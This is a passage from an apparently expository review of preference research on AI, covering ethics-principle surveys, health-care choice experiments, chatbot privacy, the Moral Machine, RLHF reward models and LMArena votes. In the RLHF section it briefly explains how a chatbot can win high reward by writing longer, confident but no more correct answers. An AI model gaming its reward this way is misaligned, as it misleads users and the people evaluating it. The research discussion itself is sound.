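Respondents also never had to accept a higher price or lower accuracy in exchange for a principle such as privacy. The survey can therefore help a developer decide which principle to work on first, but it can't show whether users would make that trade.

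Each weight also covers several promises at once. Transparency meant both that the system explains its decisions in simple terms and that its source code is public, so respondents who wanted explanations but didn't care about source code couldn't show that in their choices. If respondents assumed that a system without the safety promises was dangerous, the weight for non-maleficence partly reflects that fear.

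### Differences between countries and situations

The ranking changed with the situation. Non-maleficence gained 0.150 when the system helped with medical treatment. When the system assessed loans, fairness gained 0.114 and ranked first. In education, fairness, non-maleficence and transparency counted for less.

The differences between countries were larger. Americans differed significantly from the overall average only in giving more weight to trust. These are the weights of the four principles that differ most between the other three countries or lead the ranking there:

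| | Germany | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.229 | 0.076 | 0.372 |
| Fairness | 0.223 | 0.141 | 0.172 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.196 | 0.039 | 0.361 |
| Transparency | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.216 |

Carroll and colleagues interpret this as a cultural difference. But nearly all the weights are lower in China, which would also happen if the Chinese respondents answered more randomly. The researchers compared separate models for each country with a single model for all of them. The separate models fitted much better, but the single model forced both the tastes and the scale to be equal across countries, so the comparison doesn't show which of them differs.

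Scale doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the weights don't all shrink by the same factor. The Chinese weights for fairness and transparency are about two thirds of the German ones, but the weight for privacy is a third and the weight for non-maleficence is a fifth. So tastes probably differ somewhat too. The difference may not be between nations, though, because the Chinese respondents came from a different survey company and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans.

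### Are half of all users "ethically disengaged"?

The researchers then fitted a latent class model and named its four classes:

| Class | Share | Largest weights | Top principle chosen over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy 1.57, trust 0.53 | 83% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness 0.59, transparency 0.42 | 64% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility 0.10, sustainability 0.06 | 52% |
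| Safety-conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence 2.08, responsibility 0.71 | 89% |

Privacy ranks first largely because of the second-smallest class, the privacy-centric 13%. If we leave out that class and average the weights of the other three by size, privacy drops to sixth, behind fairness, non-maleficence, trust, transparency and responsibility. It would therefore be misleading to say that users in general put privacy first.

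The largest class has weights close to zero on everything except responsibility, which meant that developers accept legal liability and have a policy that supports whistle-blowers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that members of this class may trust institutions to oversee AI, and conclude that regulation and legal liability could satisfy them. The evidence for this is thin, because the weight of 0.10 on responsibility implies that the class prefers it to solidarity only 52% of the time.

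There are at least two other possible explanations for the near-zero weights. Some members of this class may have clicked at random. The survey had an attention check only at the start, and the researchers don't report repeating any tasks to see whether people gave the same answers. Other members may care about all the principles equally. Since every system has four principles, these people would find any two systems equally good, so their weights would also be near zero and the label "ethically disengaged" would be wrong for them.

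The number of classes is also uncertain. The researchers chose the model with the lowest BIC, and the reported values imply that they used the 9,119 choices as the sample size. Using the 829 people instead would lower the penalty for each extra parameter from 9.1 to 6.7, so a model with more classes might have had the lowest BIC.

A mixed logit should have helped to assess how much tastes differ, but its log likelihood was −6,227, worse than the ordinary logit's −6,151. The ordinary logit is the special case of the mixed logit in which the weights don't vary between people, so a properly estimated mixed logit can't fit noticeably worse. The researchers also list 11 parameters for both models, although a mixed logit needs additional ones for the spread of the weights. An error in the specification or a failed search for the best values is a more likely explanation than the researchers' conclusion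 that the extra complexity wasn't beneficial. The result is not evidence that everyone has the same tastes, and the latent class model, with a log likelihood of −5,860, suggests that they don't.

### When principles compete with accuracy

Choice experiments on AI in health care usually include accuracy, cost or waiting time, so that respondents have to give something up. The systematic review of such experiments discussed earlier covers 27 studies, with 28 experiments and 163 attributes. It compares the attributes within each of 30 applications, such as cancer screening or the diagnosis of depression. Effectiveness, which often meant diagnostic accuracy, was the most important attribute in 17 applications, and presentation format was the least important in nine.

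A single Australian study of health apps accounts for four of the 17, so these counts are not fully independent. They also depend on the levels each study used. In one Chinese study, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while the time to diagnosis varied by only half an hour, so accuracy was almost certain to matter more.

Privacy ranks much lower here than in the survey of principles. By the review's classification, 11 of the 27 studies included an attribute about privacy. It was the least important attribute in five of them and the most important in none. People may think differently about health data, but it is also easier to put privacy first when they don't have to give up anything else for it.

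Many people also want a human to check what the AI does. In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026), 533 Australians chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy, autonomy, cost, treatment delays and the use of data. They preferred systems that were accurate and that assisted a clinician rather than acting alone. On average they would pay about US$79 for a clinician's oversight, but only US$2 for the least valued change, which concerned the use of their data.

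The same team surveyed 82 professionals in radiation oncology and measured the trade-offs in time. They would give up 111 minutes to keep accuracy at its current level instead of letting it fall, and 32 minutes to have a system that assists instead of one that acts alone. They therefore valued avoiding the drop in accuracy about three and a half times as much as oversight. A smaller drop would presumably have reduced this ratio.

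In two other experiments in the review, with 1,027 people in Denmark and 596 in Singapore, respondents gave more weight to who bears responsibility than to effectiveness. The preference for human oversight is hard to interpret. Some respondents may want a person to be accountable even if the AI makes no more mistakes alone than under supervision. Others may doubt the stated accuracy and expect a doctor to catch errors. As AI systems improve, the second group could eventually accept them without a doctor, but the first would still want a person to be accountable.

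Ma, Liu and colleagues, in *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, asked 1,034 members of the public and 826 health professionals to choose between consultations with a chatbot alone, a chatbot whose advice a clinician reviews, or a doctor in person. The services also differed in accuracy, waiting time, cost and privacy. Both groups disliked the chatbot on its own. The public preferred the chatbot with clinician review, but liked the doctor best when the services were otherwise equal.

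For questions about cancer, the weight of seeing a doctor in person was 0.358 among professionals and 0.172 among the public. Professionals may value this about twice as much, or they may have answered more consistently. They also rejected both services more often, in up to 8.7% of choices, compared with less than 5% for the public.

### How a chatbot should talk about mental health

Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026), in *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, studied conduct in more detail. They first asked 414 Americans what matters to them when they seek mental health advice. Respondents repeatedly saw four of 24 features and picked the most and the least important. To score a feature, the researchers subtracted the number of times people picked it as least important from the number of times people picked it as most important, then divided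 the result by the number of times it appeared.

Clear explanations scored 0.46, the ability to assess symptoms 0.44 and attentive listening 0.36. Empathy and emotional support scored −0.04, so people picked it as least important slightly more often than as most important. They thought other features on the list mattered more, but they didn't necessarily reject empathy.

Further support after the consultation had the highest score, 0.64. This doesn't show that people value it more than explanations, because the researchers had divided the features into three lists of eight and respondents only compared features within a list. Further support was in a list with religious guidance and family involvement, while explanations were in a list with symptom assessment and cost.

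The two best features from each list became the six attributes of a second study, a choice experiment in which each attribute had two levels. In it, 268 people completed eight choice tasks about an AI chatbot, with no opt-out. They most wanted a chatbot that listens reflectively, for instance by restating what the user has said, and that asks about several symptoms. Angermayr and colleagues found that these preferences were similar whether or not people wanted a conversation partner to adapt to them.

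It is less clear how much of this is specific to chatbots. The 268 respondents belonged to a larger survey in which other people evaluated online communities or human clinicians. Of the 1,404 participants who passed the attention checks, the researchers excluded 387 who couldn't correctly say which kind of provider they had been told to evaluate. Many of those who remained may also have answered with a generic good listener in mind. The features came from research on talking to human doctors, so respondents had no way to say how a chatbot should behave in a crisis or when it should stop and refer them to a person.

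### Privacy in general-purpose assistants

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, put prices on three practices that users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude might object to. The author works for a company called Profound. 1,999 American users completed six tasks each, in which they chose between two subscription plans or neither. On average, they would pay these amounts per month to avoid each practice:

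| Practice | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review the conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Answers contain sponsored content | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| The company trains its models on the conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Privacy was a single item in the survey of principles. In this study, users would pay almost four times as much to keep people from reading their conversations as to keep the company from training on them. A developer who knows only that privacy comes first might therefore spend money on the guarantee that users value less.

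The dollar amounts are probably too high. Zou left out the "neither" answers when estimating the weights, so the figures describe only people who would take one of the plans. More than 80% of respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Some of the others may not have known that such plans exist, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trains on their conversations.

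Zou concludes that users lack information rather than motivation, because those who know the training policy use more protective tools, such as temporary chats. But using the tools could also lead people to learn about the policy. For example, someone who opens the settings to delete her history may read about it there.

What people say they want also depends on whether they see a list. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) asked an open question and sorted the answers into categories. Of the respondents, 49% wanted truthfulness and only 2% mentioned privacy. Truthfulness wasn't among the 11 principles in the four-country survey, so nobody could choose it there. People may value privacy when reminded of it but not think of it themselves. Another 18% said they didn't want AI to influence opinions or be biased, which is some evidence that people want political neutrality. An open question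 shows what comes to mind first, but not what people would give up for it.

### Refusals, honesty and autonomy

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 478 people saw genuine answers, invented answers and refusals from an AI. They rated the AI's confidence very differently for the three kinds of response, but their ratings didn't differ significantly between the experiment's four versions. A choice experiment could measure how many invented answers a user would accept to avoid one refusal, which such ratings can't show. Its attributes would include the share of refused questions and the share of wrong answers.

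*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a choice experiment on how AI systems should behave. It presents ten dilemmas, one for each pair of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user wants to resign immediately after a bad day at work, although she has little money saved and no other job. The assistant can write her resignation letter as asked, which counts as respecting autonomy, or first go through her savings and other options with her, which counts as being helpful.

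Mitic and colleagues had 1,649 American adults answer each dilemma twice, with the options in the opposite order the second time. Participants gave the same answer in 79% of cases, close to the 77% in the political surveys described earlier. They took nine seconds longer when their answers differed, which the researchers see as a sign of indecision rather than carelessness. The researchers then counted how often people favored each value. Safety came first for 32.6% of people, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%.

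No value comes first for more than a third of people, so a company that ranks the values in one fixed order will disagree with most of its users. But the share of people who put each value first is uncertain, because it depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. Among people whose first value was safety, it led their second value by an average of only 0.079 of all wins. With ten dilemmas, one additional win adds at least 0.1, so at least a fifth of these people must have had a tie for first place.

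Each pair of values also appears in only one dilemma, so it's hard to separate the effect of the values from the effect of the story. In a dilemma about satire, 74% chose autonomy. The average for the two low-stakes dilemmas, satire and a resignation letter, was 54%, so only about a third must have chosen autonomy for the letter. Most people wanted the assistant to write the satire but to discuss the resignation first. A person's general "weight on autonomy" would not predict either answer well.

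People also want different amounts of automation in different areas of life. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents wanted the least automation in emotional support (an average rating of 1.51, compared with 1.95 for medicine and 1.96 for support at work). They trusted teams of people and AI about as much as people alone (3.43 and 3.41), and both more than AI alone (3.02). These are ratings, so respondents could favour human involvement without paying for it or waiting longer.

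### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Visitors to the Moral Machine website decided whether a car in an unavoidable accident should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The dilemmas varied nine attributes, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. By the time Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in Nature in 2018, people from 233 countries and territories had made nearly 40 million decisions.

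The researchers analysed the decisions as a conjoint experiment and estimated average marginal component effects. The three strongest preferences were to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being saved was 0.49 higher for younger characters than for older ones, so visitors saved the young in about three quarters of these dilemmas.

Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. The sample was not representative. People found the website themselves, and most were university-educated men in their twenties or thirties. The millions of answers make the estimates very precise, but the estimates may not reflect the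 preferences of each country's population.

The more basic objection is that the question forces people to express a preference they may not have. Someone who thinks age shouldn't matter still has to choose between sparing an old man and a young one. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option that a self-driving car should treat people equally regardless of age, sex and status, and most people chose it. They concluded that the apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the format of the survey.

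Awad and colleagues defended their study in a published reply. Forced choices can reveal leanings that people don't like to state, whereas equal treatment is an easy answer to give when it requires no sacrifice. But someone can lean towards saving a child and still oppose a rule that requires every car to do so. The two surveys measure different things, and whether people support a rule seems more relevant to setting one than which way they lean.

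### From a preference to a rule

Preference weights are most useful when a developer has to choose between features that cost about the same and harm nobody. If users object much more to human review than to training, a company that can afford only one guarantee has good reason to choose a guarantee against human review. Weights can also help a developer choose a default that users can change.

It's much harder to justify a rule for everyone, because the survey doesn't show whether some people care more than others. The 13% with large weights on privacy may feel strongly about it, or they may have answered more consistently. A logit model also has no common unit for comparing one person's utility with another's. The survey therefore can't justify strict privacy protection on the grounds that 13% of people care intensely and most others hardly mind either way. Expressing the weights in money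 doesn't solve this, since £10 matters more to a poor user than to a rich one.

AI systems also affect people who don't use them. In the survey of principles, solidarity and sustainability, which mainly benefit workers, communities and future generations, came last. Respondents were choosing an AI system for their own treatment, loan or education, so their answers may predict which system they would like to use, but they don't show how much it should consider everyone else. The same applies to the Moral Machine. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between potential victims by age or sex. A survey in which three quarters of people save the young doesn't refute that rule, because the rule is meant to protect people whom a majority might sacrifice.

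Preferences can also change after people think about an issue or try the technology. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* describes an experiment in which Americans took part in three processes for writing AI policy.

Participants in this 2026 experiment changed their views after each process, and more so after a direct discussion than when AI agents represented them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a similar effect of experience. Participants said whether they would rather talk about an emotional event with an AI or a person, then had a five-minute conversation with one of them, sometimes not the one they had chosen. Talking to the AI shifted their preferences even if they hadn't chosen it. A rule based on a single survey could therefore be outdated once people get used to the system it governs.

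Developers may not need a single rule for conduct that mainly affects the user. Mitic and colleagues suggest offering several assistants with different priorities. They calculate that two, one prioritizing honesty and the other autonomy, would suit people better than the 23 language models they tested. But the comparison favors the hypothetical assistants, because the researchers give them scores of 100%, while a model that answers all ten dilemmas consistently can't score above 40% on any value, since each value appears in only four of them.

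Some people want an AI assistant to write a resignation letter at once, and others want it to ask about their savings first. A setting that lets each user choose could satisfy both groups. To find out whether users would prefer this to a fixed rule, researchers would have to include the setting as an option in the choice tasks.

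## Choices recorded in the use and training of AI systems

Companies that build chatbots also collect people's choices, but use them to train the systems. Usually, a judge sees a request, such as "explain how a mortgage works", with two answers to it, and picks the better one. The judges may be paid workers or ordinary users.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a number, the reward r, and predicts that

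P(first answer chosen) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))]

If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the model predicts that 69% of judges will choose the first answer. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the two-option logit with rewards in place of V and the numerator and denominator divided by exp(V(A)). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a binary logit model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents it as a random utility model with the same extreme-value noise that McFadden used.

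As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers typically start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then adjust the model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, the same maximum likelihood method survey researchers use. As with utility, only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted choice.

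Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same formula but trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### How these data differ from a survey

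The designer of a choice experiment varies features independently, but nobody does this with a chatbot's answers. One answer may be longer, friendlier and more accurate than the other, and the judge's choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

The judges also see different material. One compares two poems and another compares two pieces of code, and the developer pools their choices as if they came from one person. The resulting reward model scores whole answers. It can score an answer nobody has judged, just as a researcher can score a profile no respondent saw, but it does not give separate weights for accuracy, length or politeness.

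### Length, tone and quality

Suppose judges care only about whether an answer is correct. Each pair has one correct answer, which judges pick 90% of the time. The correct answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. Judges then pick the longer answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. A model that includes only length would give being longer a weight of ln(74/26) = 1.05, although the judges don't care about length.

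A reward model takes the whole text as input, but length is much easier to detect than correctness, so the model may partly rely on length. In a survey, this mistake would only produce a wrong estimate. But the developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot to get high rewards, and the chatbot can get them by writing longer answers that are no more correct.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that judges may also reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. Adding more judges wouldn't help if they all find the same confident mistake convincing.

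One remedy is to add the suspected features to the statistical model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a public ranking of chatbots that gives each one a Bradley–Terry score and controls for the length, formatting and loading time of its answers. This reduces the disadvantage of chatbots that give short answers. But if long answers are often better because they are more complete, controlling for length also removes some real differences in quality. Separating the effect of length from that of completeness would require a designed experiment with short and long versions of equally complete answers.

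### When judges disagree

Pooling choices from judges who disagree can lead a reward model to favor the answer with the lower average utility. Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, and 40% prefer B by 4 units. Under the logit model, 88% of the first group and 2% of the second choose A, so A gets 54% of all choices. A reward model trained on these choices will score A 0.14 higher than B. But A's average utility is 0.4 lower than B's, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

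A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.14 would also choose A 54% of the time, so anonymous choices can't distinguish the two populations. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that the average reward is impossible to learn from anonymous comparisons when judges differ. It also shows that DPO favours answers with a high Borda count, which is based on how often an answer beats the alternatives. The Borda count, like the average marginal component effect, depends on what the alternatives are.

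It isn't obvious that developers should want the average reward, though, since choices provide no common unit for different people's utility.

Judges also differ in scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that multiply the gap in rewards between two answers by a factor β for each judge. With a gap of 0.8, a judge with a β of 2 picks the better answer 83% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks it only 60% of the time. These models make sense if judges have the same tastes and differ only in how careful they are. If tastes differ too, a careful judge with unusual tastes will often disagree with the common ranking, so she will get a low β and the model will treat her preferences as noise.

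For a similar reason, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) doesn't interpret its fitted scale as a measure of judges' errors. It finds that differences in answer length can change the scale even when people's preferences are equally strong.

### What one comparison per judge can reveal

As in a survey, a 50–50 split can occur because judges are divided or because they are indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how far forced choices between two options can separate lasting disagreement from hidden indifference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some judges may have no preference until someone asks, so their answers reveal little or nothing about what they want.

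Collecting more judgments of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that comparisons of two answers can be insufficient when groups of judges have different tastes that the developer can't observe. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify the distribution of preferences.

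Asking people to rank three answers can reveal a split in preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose two answers are formal and one is chatty. In one population, half the people prefer formal answers, half prefer chatty ones, and nobody cares which formal answer they get. In another, nobody has a preference among the three. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. But if people rank all three answers, the chatty one never comes second in the divided population, while it comes second a third of the time in the indifferent one.

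Developers could also record who made each comparison and ask each person to make several, which would help for the same reason that repeated tasks help in a survey.

### Models that let judges differ

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports one of the larger attempts to measure how judges differ. In the study, 23,404 participants had natural conversations with 28 language models and evaluated them on five dimensions. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and estimates separate scores for each of 22 demographic groups, then weighted the groups to match census data.

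Age made the biggest difference, shifting ranks by an average of 2.8 places. A difference in scale alone couldn't explain this, because it would leave the order unchanged. But models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance, and people of different ages may have talked about different things.

Averages within an age group still hide disagreement among its members. Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, therefore rank models by the preferences of individual users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* keeps a common ranking but requires that no large group of users prefers a lower-ranked model to all the models near the top. Suppose 60% of users prefer any of three terse chatbots to any of three chatty ones, and 40% prefer the reverse. A Bradley–Terry ranking puts the three terse chatbots on top, although 40% of users would prefer any of the chatty ones. *Pluralistic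 Leaderboards* reports that, in simulations based on real votes, standard rankings can fail in this way and its own methods represented such groups much better.

People may also differ in how they reach a decision. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) studied choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people had considered only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. Others had simply counted the features in favour of each patient. A model with a fixed weight per dependant misrepresents both rules. Cousins and colleagues instead used each person's choices to learn how that person simplifies each feature, then combined the simplified features with a rule such as Bradley–Terry. Their models predicted choices at least as well as earlier ones and were easier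 to interpret. However, the study described each patient with a short list of features, and the text of a chatbot's answer doesn't come with such a list.

### Votes between chatbots

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, uses votes on LMArena, a public website, to estimate weights for separate features. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed chatbots. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or rate both as bad, and then learns which chatbots wrote them. The data cover 241,768 of these comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025.

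The website picks the chatbots at random, so fans can't bias the contest by choosing their favorites. But the features of the answers still vary together. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely did. Between the two periods, the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens (words or parts of words), and the chatbots also became more capable.

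Caoui describes each answer by its length, formatting, readability and tone, and each chatbot by its benchmark scores, the amount of text it can process and whether it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The model is a mixed logit in which the weight of a feature depends on both the person and the request:

weight = average + (effect of the request) + σ × ν

Here ν is a random draw from a standard normal distribution for each person, and σ is the estimated spread of tastes between people. Three numbers that summarise the request determine its effect. "Both bad" is the opt-out, and Caoui leaves out ties.

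These are some of the weights, estimated from 85,257 votes. The last column follows from the assumed normal distribution:

| Feature | Average weight | Spread between people (σ) | Implied share with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score 10 points higher | 0.34 | 0.08 | almost 0% |
| Answer longer by one standard deviation | 0.69 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Contains a table | 0.21 | 0.85 | 40% |
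| Contains an emoji | 0.09 | 1.18 | 47% |
| Tentative instead of neutral tone | −0.22 | 0.26 | 80% |

People largely agree that more capable chatbots are better, but they disagree about style. An ordinary logit with the same weights for everyone gives length a weight of only 0.09, probably because it pools people who like long answers with people who don't.

The value of a chatbot's abilities varies more between requests than between people, while the value of its style varies more between people. Higher scores on coding benchmarks raise the appeal of answers about mathematics and code, but lower it for at least half of the requests for writing, conversation or information. Caoui suggests that chatbots may write less fluently as they get better at coding. However, only 70 chatbots or groups of chatbots have their own score in the model, and those with good coding scores may differ in other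 ways.

Reasoning models are less popular than other models with the same benchmark scores. Caoui attributes this to their slowness, which is plausible, but the data can't test it because they don't include waiting times.

The estimate of how much tastes vary between people is also less certain than the number of votes suggests. The 2025 data identify visitors only within a session, and sessions average about 1.2 contests, compared with 2.1 per user in 2024. For most of the 2025 visitors, Caoui can't check whether someone who likes a long answer once will like one again. The estimates rely instead on the 2024 users, on votes for "both bad" and on the assumption that tastes follow a normal distribution.

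Longer answers may win because they are more complete. The model has a separate constant for each chatbot, which adjusts for some chatbots being both better and wordier on average, but this doesn't help if a chatbot's longer answers to a given request are also its better ones. Caoui acknowledges that the weight of 0.69 probably reflects completeness as well as a taste for long answers.

### Who votes

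LMArena attracts researchers, engineers and other technically minded people. Mathematics and coding make up 21% of its English contests, while on ChatGPT their share fell from 12% to about 5% between 2024 and 2025. Caoui reweights the requests to match what ChatGPT users ask. This corrects for the topics but not for the voters' tastes, and voters may notice differences in quality that most users would miss. In that case the estimated preference weights are too large, so Caoui treats the estimated gains from better chatbots as upper limits.

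Caoui calls the votes revealed preferences. They are closer to real behaviour than survey answers are, because voters ask their own questions and read real answers. But voters give up nothing by voting and don't commit to using the chatbot. The choices also don't involve prices, so the votes alone can't show what people would pay for a better answer.

### Intelligence or style?

Caoui then uses the weights to estimate how much better off users were with the chatbots available in July 2025 than with those of July 2024. To separate the effect of intelligence from that of style, he first gives the 2025 chatbots the average style of the 2024 ones. If users pick the best chatbot for every request, their average utility rises from 4.60 to 5.66 with the old style and to 6.35 with the new one. Intelligence accounts for 61% of the total gain of 1.75, and style for 39%. Intelligence accounts for 71%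 of the gain in coding but 56% in practical advice.

The split depends on counting all the benefit of longer answers as style, although part of it is probably completeness. The "intelligence" share also includes the effect of additional chatbots becoming available. In a logit model, doubling the number of equally good options adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the expected utility of the best one, even if none has improved. Some of the gain of 1.06 may therefore come from having more chatbots to choose from.

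Caoui also reports that the benefit to users grew by 38%, a gain of 1.75 from a starting value of 4.60. If users stick to one company, the gain is almost the same, 1.83, but the starting value is only 3.38, so the growth is 54%. These percentages depend on where utility is set to zero, much like the values of health states. Here zero is the average appeal of voting "both bad", which isn't the same as having no chatbot.

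The dollar amounts have the same weakness. Caoui applies the two percentages to a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month from chatbots in 2024, which gives gains of about $37 and $53 a month. The split between intelligence and style is less affected by this weakness, because it compares two differences in utility and the zero point of utility cancels out.

### Choices or instructions?

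A user could also give an AI agent a written description of what she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether this works better than showing the agent her past choices.

The participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which offered different sums of money with different probabilities. With these choices in view, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Afterwards they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received the participant's instructions.

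Besides a fixed $5, each participant was paid according to one randomly drawn decision, which could be her own or one that an agent had made for her. She therefore had a reason to choose honestly and to write useful instructions. The analysis covers 267 American adults, after the researchers removed 6 people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

| What the prediction is based on | New choices predicted correctly |
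|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her choices on easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A logit model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if the choices came from harder questions or from questions designed to catch departures from standard economic theory. But the instructions were easy to match, because they raised the agent's accuracy by only six percentage points over what it could guess without knowing the person.

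The logit model in the last row has a risk-attitude parameter for each person and a random term. It did as well as Claude, so the advantage of using choices doesn't depend on a language model. There may be little room for any method to do much better, since people in the political surveys described earlier gave the same answer to a repeated question only 77% of the time.

Ellis and Huang conclude that most of the gap arises because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Claude's instructions worked about as well as the choices themselves, although Claude had no more information than the participants. They were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239.

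Choices had the largest advantage over instructions when people departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone may prefer a certain sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair of options divides both probabilities by four, so under the theory the person's preference shouldn't change. Each such reversal lowered prediction accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and by 2.6 with choices. People with several reversals presumably have preferences that are harder to describe.

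On average the difference was small, and it varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Most people couldn't tell which group they were in. When asked to pick one of the two agents, 56% of the participants whose agents differed in accuracy picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. On average, those who picked the agent with instructions thought it was more accurate, but it was less accurate.

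The main results were similar with GPT-5.4. But when an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A user who gives an agent both may get different decisions depending on which company's model she uses. Ellis and Huang link this difference to how the two companies train their models, but the models differ in many other ways, so comparing two of them can't establish the cause.

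The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which favours past choices over written instructions. An agent can learn little about how someone wants her emails answered from her choices between lotteries, but a written instruction can cover situations that haven't come up yet.

### What people mean by "truthful"

Instructions can also be ambiguous. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI as part of PRISM, a survey about chatbots. The 49% who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it.

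Most people who wrote "be truthful" wanted facts. Others wanted an AI that cites reliable sources or follows expert consensus, some wanted it to present all sides and let them decide, and a few wanted knowledge even if it is unpopular. If two of these people had to choose between a medical answer that gives the official advice and one that gives equal space to its critics, they could easily choose differently. A reward model trained on their choices would learn only that opinions are divided.

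Respondents disagreed about other wishes. Of the 15% who mentioned how human the AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human-like and 33% wanted it to be less so. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. These categories are somewhat subjective. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

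Chatbots may still invent facts because the judges who compare answers often can't tell which one is accurate, even if developers know that users want accurate answers. The evidence therefore doesn't show, contrary to the researchers' argument, that the cause is a failure of current training methods to identify what people want.

Many respondents also asked the AI to admit when it isn't sure, yet LMArena voters tended to prefer less tentative answers. The two groups consist of different people, and Caoui's category includes phrases like "this might help", which can sound evasive without admitting doubt. But the same person could want honesty about uncertainty in general and still prefer the confident answer when comparing two side by side.

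Conditional preferences are hard to infer from a few choices, even though they are easy to write down. One respondent wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". To learn this from her choices, a developer would have to see what she prefers both when she has asked for a human tone and when she hasn't.

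## Experiments in which language models do the choosing

Researchers now also give choice tasks to language models, for two reasons. Some want a substitute for human respondents, since a model can answer thousands of tasks quickly and cheaply. This works if the model chooses as people do. Others want to know how a model decides when it acts for somebody, such as by booking a hotel room. They study the model's own choices and use human answers only for comparison.

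### Can a model stand in for respondents?

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave the same choice tasks to a broadly representative sample of Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each task showed two life stories of three to five paragraphs and asked which life the respondent would prefer. The 28 basic stories covered subjects such as family, work, hobbies and cause of death. The researchers randomised household income, age at death (60 to 90), the period in which the person lived, and sentences about hardship at work and good health within these stories.

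The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match the adult population. GPT-5.4 answered the same tasks twice, once immediately and once after reasoning. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model is very unlikely to have learned them in training.

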